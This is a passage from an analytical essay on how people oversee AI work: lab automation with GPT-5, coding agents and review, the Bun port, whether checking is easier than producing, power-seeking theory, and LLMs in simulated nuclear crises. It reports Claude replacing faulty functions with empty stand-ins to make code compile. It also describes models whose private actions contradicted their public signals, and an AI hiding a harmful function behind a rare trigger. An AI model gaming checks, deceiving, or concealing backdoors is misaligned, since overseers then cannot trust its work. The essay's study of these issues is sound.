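| Setting the goal | People chose the number of colonies | People chose the cost per gram |
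| Framing the question | People wrote the prompts once and kept them fixed | People changed the model's tools, data and ingredients between rounds |
| Choosing among answers | Scientists postponed variants that needed unusual materials | Software rejected faulty designs, then ranked the rest or picked at random |
| Checking | Scientists retested the leading variants after the last round | Robots made four copies of each mixture, and people retested some of the best by hand |
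| Carrying out | Scientists | Robots, after people had prepared and loaded the materials |
| Observing and reporting back | Scientists counted colonies and uploaded the data | Instruments and code |
| Remembering | The prompts carried the best results forward | Data files carried the results forward |
| Stopping | The companies | The companies |

At Ginkgo, robots took over most of the physical work and code took over the reporting. The robots made it practical to repeat every measurement, which the first project had not done. In an attempt to automate the choice among designs, a second language model acted as a senior scientist and graded GPT-5's designs in the first three rounds. The grading had no clear benefit. Designs with high and low grades both produced good mixtures, and costs kept falling after the companies switched to random selection.

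### What the staff changed between rounds

Smith and colleagues write that people mostly just prepared, loaded and unloaded materials in the experiments. But the staff also changed the loop as the experiments went on, sometimes in response to complaints in GPT-5's output.

The model wrote notes on each round, and the early ones recorded differences of more than 40 per cent between supposedly identical wells. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand and altered several so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, which reduced the typical variation to 17 per cent. GPT-5 also suggested so many new ingredients that the staff asked it to rank them and then bought those that were commercially available.

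After the third round, the staff switched to a different DNA template and improved how they made the cell extract. For the fourth, they gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, data analysis tools, more detailed measurements, and the draft paper in which Jewett's group described the record it was trying to beat. The biggest jump in performance followed. Because so many things changed at once, nobody can say how much of the jump came from GPT-5's own ideas.

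According to Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Jewett called the resulting recipe "broadly similar" to his own and said it was hard to know how much his group's work had helped. There is some evidence in the model's favour. Before it had seen the draft paper, GPT-5 suggested replacing one group of expensive ingredients with cheaper relatives, a substitution that had been central to Jewett's advance.

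The cost figures show another human contribution. The cell extract and the DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the cost of Jewett's recipe. Ginkgo's standard workflow put the same amount of each into every well, less than Jewett had used, so GPT-5 apparently had little control over the two most expensive items. A litre of Jewett's mixture cost $1,676, and a litre of the new one comes to about $1,280. All the other ingredients together had cost Jewett only about $144 a litre, so even free replacements for them couldn't explain a saving of nearly $400.

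The rest of the gain came from the higher yield. The higher yield alone would have brought the protein to about $551 a gram, and the lower cost per litre alone would have brought it to about $535, so each change on its own was worth a little over a fifth of the original price. GPT-5 deserves much of the credit for finding mixtures that yielded more protein from less extract and DNA, though it had better extract to work with by then.

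The winning figure of $422 also came from people, who retested promising mixtures in small tubes after robots had done the searching in plates. Tubes let in more oxygen, and the cheapest mixture made about ten times as much protein in them as in the plates.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that improving the procedures and handling the ingredients required human oversight. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Buntz that people had chosen the scientific direction, the objective and the limits of the experiment, while GPT-5 worked out the details. Her account fairly describes the start of the project but leaves out how much people altered the conditions later.

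### Mistakes that got through

Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws, but all 480 had already passed the software check. The companies had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail the check.

One faulty plate had only two sugars in each test well because GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly. In the other, the model tried to override the fixed amount of one liquid to make room for more ingredients, and the wells were too full. Ginkgo changed the software to catch this in future.

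Scientific American probably describes the second case too. It reports that GPT-5 set the amount of water to a negative number, and that the technicians noticed but ran the experiment anyway with a slightly larger volume. Smith and colleagues, however, write that they discovered both flaws only after running the plates. If the magazine is right, someone at the robots was still checking the designs and decided that this one was worth running, whereas the paper's account would mean that the people loading the machines let an impossible recipe through.

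### Why the project has two sizes

Published accounts differ on how many experiments the robots ran because the paper gives two sets of figures. The results section reports 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures, while the discussion gives more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures. OpenAI's post and several press reports use the larger figures. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* gives 580 plates for the tests and 480 for the designs.

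Smith and colleagues don't explain the gap. Both sets average about 62 mixtures per plate, so the larger one probably includes about 100 additional plates. Retests of successful mixtures can't explain the gap, because they would add plates but no new mixtures. The extra plates might have fallen outside the six rounds, or their results might never have gone back to GPT-5. But OpenAI's post assigns all 36,000 mixtures to the six rounds, which counts against the first explanation.

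The smaller set is safer to use because the paper breaks it down by round. Even so, its plates add up to 480 but its mixtures add up to 28,008, about 1,500 short of the stated total. These discrepancies don't affect the cost of the best mixture, but they make it harder to say how much experimenting the loop needed to find it.

### The same kind of advice for novices

The staff at Red Queen Bio and Ginkgo knew how to handle delicate materials and could often tell when something had gone wrong. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested what people without such skills could do with a language model's help. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no relevant laboratory experience. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, but apart from safety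 rules, nobody taught them how to use it.

The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Their tasks represented the stages of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

Four people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without them (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to an increase of about 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 40.4 and 18.8 per cent. Given the low rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

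The models did seem to help people get further. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of people with models completed the step. In growing cells, the task where the models helped most, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. A pooled analysis of all the tasks suggested that a model made people about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, though the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

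The participants' chat records suggest why good advice wasn't enough for them to finish. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the cloning task they often named the wrong DNA sequences or materials. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but asked for the right ones about equally often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, may be unable to recognise a wrong answer or ask a better question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

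The trial had no group of experienced scientists, so it can't measure how much an executor's skill matters. Comparing it with the GPT-5 projects gives only a rough idea, because the tasks were different and GPT-5 was available to the novices only for the last two weeks. But the effect of skill can be very large in a long procedure. Suppose two people follow the same perfect instructions for a procedure in which ten steps all have to work. If one gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, they will complete the procedure in 60 per cent of attempts, while the other, who gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, will complete it in only 11 per cent.

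Lack of skill also makes the feedback less informative. If an experienced scientist tries a variant and gets few colonies, the variant is probably at fault, but if a novice gets none, the cause could be either the advice or the novice's handling, and a report of "it didn't work" doesn't show the model which to correct. The Red Queen Bio robot was much less productive than a human, but it was consistent enough that its results could be used to distinguish better procedures from worse ones. A loop can work with an executor like that, but it has far more trouble with one whose mistakes vary between attempts, because the results then contain little information about the plan.

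People without laboratory skills may now be able to pay for robots to do the work. On 2 March 2026 Ginkgo opened its robotic laboratory to outside researchers at prices from $39 a run, according to Scientific American. Hong and colleagues caution that their estimates may not apply once models come with tools that automate laboratory work. Renting robots still involves other people, though. In the GPT-5 project, Ginkgo's employees wrote all the procedures that the robots followed, and GPT-5 could only choose what went into the wells.

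## Software that people run without reading it

Code written by a model can run on the same computer that displays it, so no laboratory is needed. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, used the name "vibe coding" for programming in which the person hardly looks at the code (post reprinted in Willison, 2025). Karpathy told a coding tool what he wanted, often by voice, and accepted every change without reading it. When the program produced an error message, he pasted it into the tool without comment, which usually fixed the problem. When it didn't, he worked around the fault or asked for random changes until it went away.

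Karpathy set the goal and could stop whenever he liked, but otherwise he mostly relayed results. A scaffold could have copied the error messages he pasted without comment. His one check was to run the program and look at what it did. When he asked for a sidebar's padding to be halved, he could see at a glance whether that had worked, but he would not have seen a flaw that let strangers read other people's passwords.

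According to Gizmodo's *Even the Inventor of Vibe Coding Says Vibe Coding Can’t Cut It*, Karpathy recommended vibe coding for "throwaway weekend projects" and later said that coding agents were unhelpful when he tried them. Willison (2025), in *Will the future of software development run on vibes?*, thought it useful for prototypes but argued that developers are responsible for any code they put their name to. By mid-2026, professional programmers were using much of the same loop on software with millions of users.

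### What people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026 it required the user's approval for each action by default, as Auto-GPT had, though users could switch on full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined interactive sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of their sessions, and the share rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

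More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic defines a turn as the period from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

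That is plausible, but the figures also fit other explanations. Anyone in the sample who had reached 750 sessions by February, when the post appeared, had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Not every interruption is a check, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 32 per cent of the time to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent of the time because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also have to be present to monitor Claude. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by early January one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes.

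On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than users interrupt it. In about 35 per cent of its stops, it offers the user a choice between approaches. This returns the choice to the user, but only at points the model selects.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so even a careful user might approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, perhaps because they can compare a plan with what they want, whereas they would often have to work out what the command in a prompt does.

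Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which sorts actions into safe and risky, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

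The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11 per cent of the commands through.

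On 14 August, the classifier replaced the prompts by default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Otherwise, these users set the task and can interrupt, but software does the step-by-step checking.

### More changes than people can review

Programmers who work in teams usually have a later check as well. They submit their work as a pull request, a bundle of changes that colleagues can read and comment on before it becomes part of the program.

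*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened to this check at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. AI probably accounts for only part of the rise, since the study's main estimate of its effect is a factor of 1.46. By the end of the period, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

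The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, and the company made up most of the difference with automated reviews.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

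The total number of pull requests had grown so much that people were still commenting on more of them than before. But the 32 per cent that no human reviewed now equalled roughly the number the whole company had produced in early 2025. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, they found that those written by AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review.

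The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed roughly flat. He and colleagues take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that they can't rule out problems that these measures miss. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality once reviewers approve most changes without comment, and nobody undoes a faulty change until somebody notices the fault.

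Evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related projects at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the median gap between these and pull requests with such a trace was 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the data by contributor removed the gap. The review rate fell below 30 per cent for people who run many agents. It was already only about 50 per cent for this group in early 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use, so the agents can't explain all of the difference.

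*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that project teams closed most pull requests written by a person with AI without explicit review. Teams approved these pull requests faster and with less scrutiny when they came from developers who owned little of the existing code than when they came from core members. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people often steered the agent instead of independently reviewing what it wrote. Someone who has spent an hour steering an agent knows what the code is meant to do, but is now something like its co-author and a poor substitute for a fresh reader.

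### Eleven days to port Bun

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. In May 2026 he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how one engineer supervised the work in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5.

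Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. He tried the guide on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another made the corrections.

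At its fastest, the system produced about 1,300 lines a minute. The finished change added about a million lines, which would take a person 35 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original, but much of the time he was checking that the reviewing copies caught discrepancies. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of the code. For example, at one stage Claude was getting files to compile by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

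The strongest evidence that the port worked came from Bun's own tests. They are written in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests can run on both versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks. Each failure went back to Claude as a new task until the whole suite passed on all six platforms. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the code.

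Sumner reports that the port introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. His team has fixed them all, and the port also fixes 128 bugs in the old version. Claude Code has run on the port since 17 June, but most people running the new code probably didn't know it was new. Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed, and Willison (2026) had to search the copy on his machine for a version number to confirm the change.

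Few projects could copy this. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists what the port required: a motivated engineer who knew the program very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it would work. At Anthropic's public prices, the port cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do it by hand.

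### What reading, testing and proof each miss

People can check a program by reading it, by running it on examples, or by proving mathematically that it has some property. The following function is supposed to report whether a year is a leap year:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose a leap-year function returns true whenever the year is divisible by 4. Century years are leap years only if they're divisible by 400, so the function is correct for 2000 but wrong for 2100. Someone who tested it on every year from 1901 to 2099 would find no errors.

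A reader who doesn't know about century years would approve the function believing it was correct, though the mistake would be obvious to anyone who does. Whether reading the code catches a mistake also depends on whether the reader is still paying attention, as the experiment with planted commands showed.

Testing catches mistakes that no reader thought of, but only for the inputs somebody tries. Testing every possible input is rarely feasible. A function that takes a single 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to test them all.

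A formal proof covers every input. A programmer could prove that `is_leap` returns true exactly when the year is divisible by 4. The proof would be valid, but the function would still be wrong, because most century years aren't leap years. Somebody still has to check the specification, the exact statement of what the program should do. It may be much shorter than the program, but the person checking it still needs to know the rule for century years.

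Rust's compiler supplies a limited proof of this kind. It guarantees that ordinary Rust code never uses memory after releasing it. The guarantee doesn't cover code marked "unsafe", which is about 4 per cent of Bun's Rust, or what libraries in other languages do. In one file, the translated code instructed a C library to close a connection later, then released memory that the library still needed. The code compiled, but a copy of Claude reviewing it found the mistake.

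At least one of the 19 regressions got past the compiler, the tests and the reviewing copies. A line in the Zig version checked a condition and, as part of the check, added a file to a list that Bun uses to refresh web pages during development. The Rust line looked nearly the same, but Rust removes this kind of check from the release builds that users receive, so those builds never added the file and refreshing failed for some projects. It still worked in the debug builds that programmers use.

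### Is checking easier than producing?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that people can't make a superhuman AI safe by checking its work. He held that there is no output people can check that is also powerful enough to matter decisively, as a plan to prevent anyone from ever building a dangerous AI would be. The consequences of such an output would play out in a world that people only partly understand, and an AI better than people at the subject would have considered possibilities that they couldn't think through.

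Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He considered the claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because experience in almost every field of research and development suggests that checking work is much easier than producing it. If he is right, people could get valuable work, including AI safety research, from an AI they don't fully trust.

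Part of the disagreement is about what the checker has to establish. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given the answer 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. To establish that a program never does anything harmful, the checker has to rule out harm on every possible input. Christiano's examples from research and development mostly resemble the multiplication, since people can check whether an engine reaches its target efficiency, but Yudkowsky is worried about hidden harm.

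The Bun port supports Christiano's position, but it took place under very good conditions. Running the tests took far less effort than translating the code by hand would have, but programmers had spent years writing those tests, and the old version showed what the new one was supposed to do. A plan for something nobody has done before has no such tests and no earlier version to compare it with. The team could also fix the 19 regressions after they were discovered, whereas Yudkowsky had in mind outputs that people get only one chance to use safely.

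Deliberate faults can also be harder to find than accidental ones. A test suite with a million checks has a good chance of catching an accidental mistake that affects many inputs. But an AI that wanted to hide a harmful function could make it respond to just one of the 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and random testing would almost certainly never trigger it. A proof could rule the function out, but only if the specification forbade that kind of harm.

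People can use other AI systems to help them check, as Sumner did, and this is the most promising answer to the shortage of human attention. It works best when the reviewers make different mistakes from the author and from each other. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults, both will miss 1 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but 10 per cent if they miss the same faults. Sumner's reviewing copies had separate instructions and context but ran on the same model as the authoring copies.

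People may not check, even if Christiano is right that they can. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, so recognising one was far easier than writing a program, but more than 86 per cent of the testers still approved the command. Programmers can also check unusually well, since they can run the code and see whether it works before they release it. Anthropic notes that verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort, and that in some fields it takes the same expertise as producing it.

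## AI advisers in simulated crises, and plans that include gaining power

An operator who can't verify a whole plan may still recognise some of its steps. Plans with very different goals often begin the same way, with raising money, finding allies or getting into a position to make decisions. Someone who takes such a step gains power, even if power was not an end in itself for either that person or the AI system that proposed the step.

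### Steps that serve many goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called a similar idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The aims he lists are staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

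Both were writing about agents, but Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He noted that hardly anyone has a drive to file a tax return, yet filing one prevents trouble that would interfere with many other goals. A tax program can recommend filing without wanting anything. The thesis depends on a step's effects, so it can be true of a plan no matter who makes it or carries it out.

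When an oracle plans and a person acts, the items on the list take a different form. The resources are the operator's money and contacts. Staying in existence includes keeping the operator in the job and, as Armstrong pointed out, keeping the oracle in use. Keeping the goal unchanged can limit the operator's freedom to stop. A plan scored on today's goal may fail if the operator changes their mind next month, so plans that make it hard to back out, for instance through a long contract or a public promise of the result, will tend to score well.

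Philosophers disagree about whether rational agents have to protect their goals, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that they don't. That dispute matters less for a planning query, because the question fixes the goal while the oracle ranks plans.

### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the thesis a mathematical form. A small example shows the core idea. A traveller at a fork can turn left, towards one village, or right, to a junction with roads to three others. If each of the four villages is equally likely to suit the traveller best, turning right is correct three times in four.

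There are 24 ways to rank four villages from best to worst. The village on the left comes first in six of them, and one of the villages on the right comes first in the other 18. The proof works by swapping the value of the left village with that of one on the right, which turns any ranking with the left village first into one with a right village first. Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this for models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. Roughly, if one choice offers a copy of everything another offers and something more, it is the best choice for most goals.

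Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost ends up at a single "game over" screen, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of other positions. Most ways of scoring the game therefore make it best not to die immediately, although most of them are very different from the game's real scoring. The researchers draw the same conclusion about an AI agent that people can switch off.

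They define the power of a position as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals. If each village is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, the best of three is worth 3/4 on average and the best of two is worth 2/3, so a junction with three roads gives more power than one with two. But more power isn't always worth a detour. In an example from the paper's appendix, the agent in effect chooses between a junction that leads to three villages and a short cut to two of them. The junction gives more power, but the short cut is better for two-thirds of goals, because only an agent that values the third village most needs the junction.

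An obvious objection is that real goals aren't chosen at random. If 70 per cent of travellers live in the village on the left, turning right is correct for only 30 per cent of them. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good goal, which makes some goals more likely than others. They also caution that their results cover only optimal behaviour in finite models and don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

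In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow calls it a fair concern that an AI trained for a task would be more likely to want to perform that task than to want something random. He sets this concern aside and argues that even if goals are random, most of Bostrom's list doesn't follow. Random goals are equally likely to favour either of two actions. When there are more options, he finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance, keeping one's present goals, and choices that lead to further choices, but no general bias towards survival or resources.

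One of his examples gives the same result as the fork in the road. An agent is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. With five prizes, only one of the five plans takes the first, so an agent with random goals waits on the first day with probability 4/5. Another example shows why having more choices differs from staying safe. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six but otherwise leads to the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with safety, so the agent will probably play.

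Gallow also distinguishes having something from pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Bostrom infers that agents will probably seek resources because resources would be useful to them, and Gallow is right that this inference must also account for what agents would have to give up to get them.

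His result about pairs of actions is less damaging than it sounds, because any two plans can be equally likely to beat each other even when nearly all plans start with the same step, as in the game with the prizes. How often random goals favour a step therefore depends on how many plans contain it and on how one spreads probability over goals. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow named the second factor as the point someone might object to.

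### Models that recommend and models that decide

Counting arguments concern ideal planners, but researchers have also observed what language models do in simulated international crises, where states compete for territory and influence. In some of these studies the model recommends a move, as an oracle would, and in others it makes the move itself and no person can reject it.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) compares what different models advise states to do. The models differed most on whether to escalate a conflict and whether to intervene in one. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Gemini 1.5 Pro-002 and Qwen2 72B recommended significantly more escalation than the others. Models also often gave less aggressive advice for China and Russia than for the United States and the United Kingdom. If the advice depended only on what was useful to the state's goal, competent models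 should mostly agree, so much of the variation must come from the models themselves.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had earlier put models in charge of simulated states. Apart from GPT-4, the models did little to calm matters, even in a neutral scenario. The researchers suggested that the training text might be responsible, but they didn't test this. All of these models are now several generations old.

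The most detailed results come from newer models, which also made the decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who tolerated risk.

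On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other side's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. They moved at the same time, choosing their actions from about 30 descriptions that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored each action, with concessions below zero, the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and full nuclear war at 1,000, but gave the models only the descriptions. To represent accidents, the program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and disclosed the accident only to the model that had made the move.

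At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Each model made 14 appearances, if a game against itself counts as two, and Payne's percentages correspond to these numbers of appearances:

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of strategic strikes | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
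| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Gemini chose full nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it but reached it twice, when accidents raised a lesser nuclear action to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting line, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In open-ended games it used nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline it used them in all eight appearances and won six. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the story.

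A program, rather than a human operator, closed the loop in these games. It collected the moves, worked out the results and put them into the next prompt, and nobody could refuse a move. Payne remarks that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, though defence ministries are already exploring how AI could support human judgement in a crisis. If the same models had been advising human leaders, the leaders could have rejected their advice on any turn.

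They would also have noticed some of the deception, because a leader following deceptive advice would have to announce one thing and order another. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

### What the escalation is evidence of

The prompts in these games supplied some of the motive for seeking power, so the games don't prove that models seek it on their own. In one scenario, the instructions included the words "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude repeated them when it explained why it had to press its advantage. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and models playing that leader wrote about the strategic value of being unpredictable. To test whether the models would escalate without this language, researchers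 could remove it and keep the forces and rules the same.

The scenario doesn't fully explain how far the models escalated, however. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, a game between Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats and ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in that scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Payne suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 more restrained, though he acknowledges that an outsider can't prove this. He also suggests, as one possibility among several, that Cold War writing about usable tactical weapons may have influenced all three models.

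Claude also seems to have borrowed some of its reasoning. In one game it argued that if it backed down, rivals around the world would learn that pressure worked. A reputation for firmness is a good example of an instrumental subgoal, since it could help a state with almost anything. But the simulation contained only two states, so there were no other rivals who could learn this. Claude probably took the argument from the scenario or from its training text, where it is common, rather than working it out from what would happen next in the game.

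Escalation is also a poor measure of power in Turner and colleagues' sense. Full nuclear war resembles the "game over" screen in Pac-Man because it closes off nearly everything a state might want later. A small concession might preserve far more options, yet the models never made one. So a model that always tried to keep its options open might have behaved quite differently from the ones Payne observed.

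Seeking leverage may have been good advice. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 had more nuclear strength than its opponents, by 57 per cent to 43, but lost every game against another model because its opponents learned that it wouldn't use that strength. An adviser who wanted it to win would have told it to be more threatening. But threats often failed too. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which ranged from signals to actual use. Whether the escalation was sound depends on how many deaths a victory would be worth. That remains open, because Payne assumes that the players want security for their state but says that the code doesn't make this explicit.

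He had no human players to compare the models with, but he cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

Nuclear crises are an unusual setting for testing whether models advise people to gain power, because the contest is already about power. HustleGPT has the same problem, since Fall's stated goal was money. A better test would take ordinary business and personal problems, vary the goal, and count how often a model's plan includes gaining money, influence or control that the goal doesn't require. Scorers would need to compare the plans with those of good human advisers, who also tell clients to save money and make useful contacts.

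### An adviser without goals

An adviser doesn't need any goals to lead its user towards power. Suppose a mother wants the town to build a safe crossing outside her child's school, and she asks a predictor how likely each of two plans is to succeed. A petition would take her ten hours and has a 0.50 chance of success. Standing for the town council to press for the crossing would take 1,000 hours and has a 0.55 chance. If she picks the plan with the higher forecast, as the founder did, she will stand for the council.

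She would probably be making a mistake. If the crossing is worth 2,000 hours of her time, the petition is worth 0.50 × 2,000 − 10 = 990 hours to her, and the council seat only 0.55 × 2,000 − 1,000 = 100 hours. Gallow wants other things too, so he doesn't try to become a billionaire. The mother also wants other things, but she left them out of her question, so they don't affect the ranking. A person with moderate ambitions can therefore end up following a much more ambitious plan.

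The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that claims like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Choosing actions by forecast implies a simple account, in which an action promotes the goal if it makes the goal more likely. By that standard, any resource that raises the goal's probability by a fraction of a percentage point is worth getting, whatever the side effects left out of the question. A tight deadline offers some protection. Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no use for wealth or better technology because getting them would delay the milk.

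The effect can build up over several rounds. Suppose the mother wins her seat and then wants the library to stay open later. The predictor gives her a 0.4 chance of success if she speaks at the next meeting and a 0.6 chance if she first becomes chair of the budget committee. If she follows the higher forecast, she will chair the committee after asking only two questions, even though neither the crossing nor the library involved power and every forecast was honest. She chose each step herself, but she may never have decided she wanted a political career.

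Keeping options open can also be what a person needs. If a school-leaver doesn't know what she wants to study, an adviser may tell her to take mathematics because many courses require it. The adviser is like someone directing a traveller who hasn't named a village, so the three-in-four argument applies until the student says she wants to be a dancer.

The mother's simplest remedy is to include the time each plan takes in her question, or to ask for a second forecast without the step that brings power and compare the two. She would then see that 990 extra hours add five percentage points to the forecast. This is easy with two short plans, but in a plan with hundreds of steps, she might not recognise which ones increase her power, and removing one could make later ones impossible. She may also not want to ask if she has come to enjoy being on the council.

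## The SCHUFA ruling, when a credit score counts as the decision

The mother who joined the town council by following forecasts was choosing for herself, but a bank that buys a credit score is acting on a forecast about someone else. In 2023 the European Union's highest court had to rule on who makes the decision when a bank nearly always refuses people who get a low score from a credit agency.

### A refused loan
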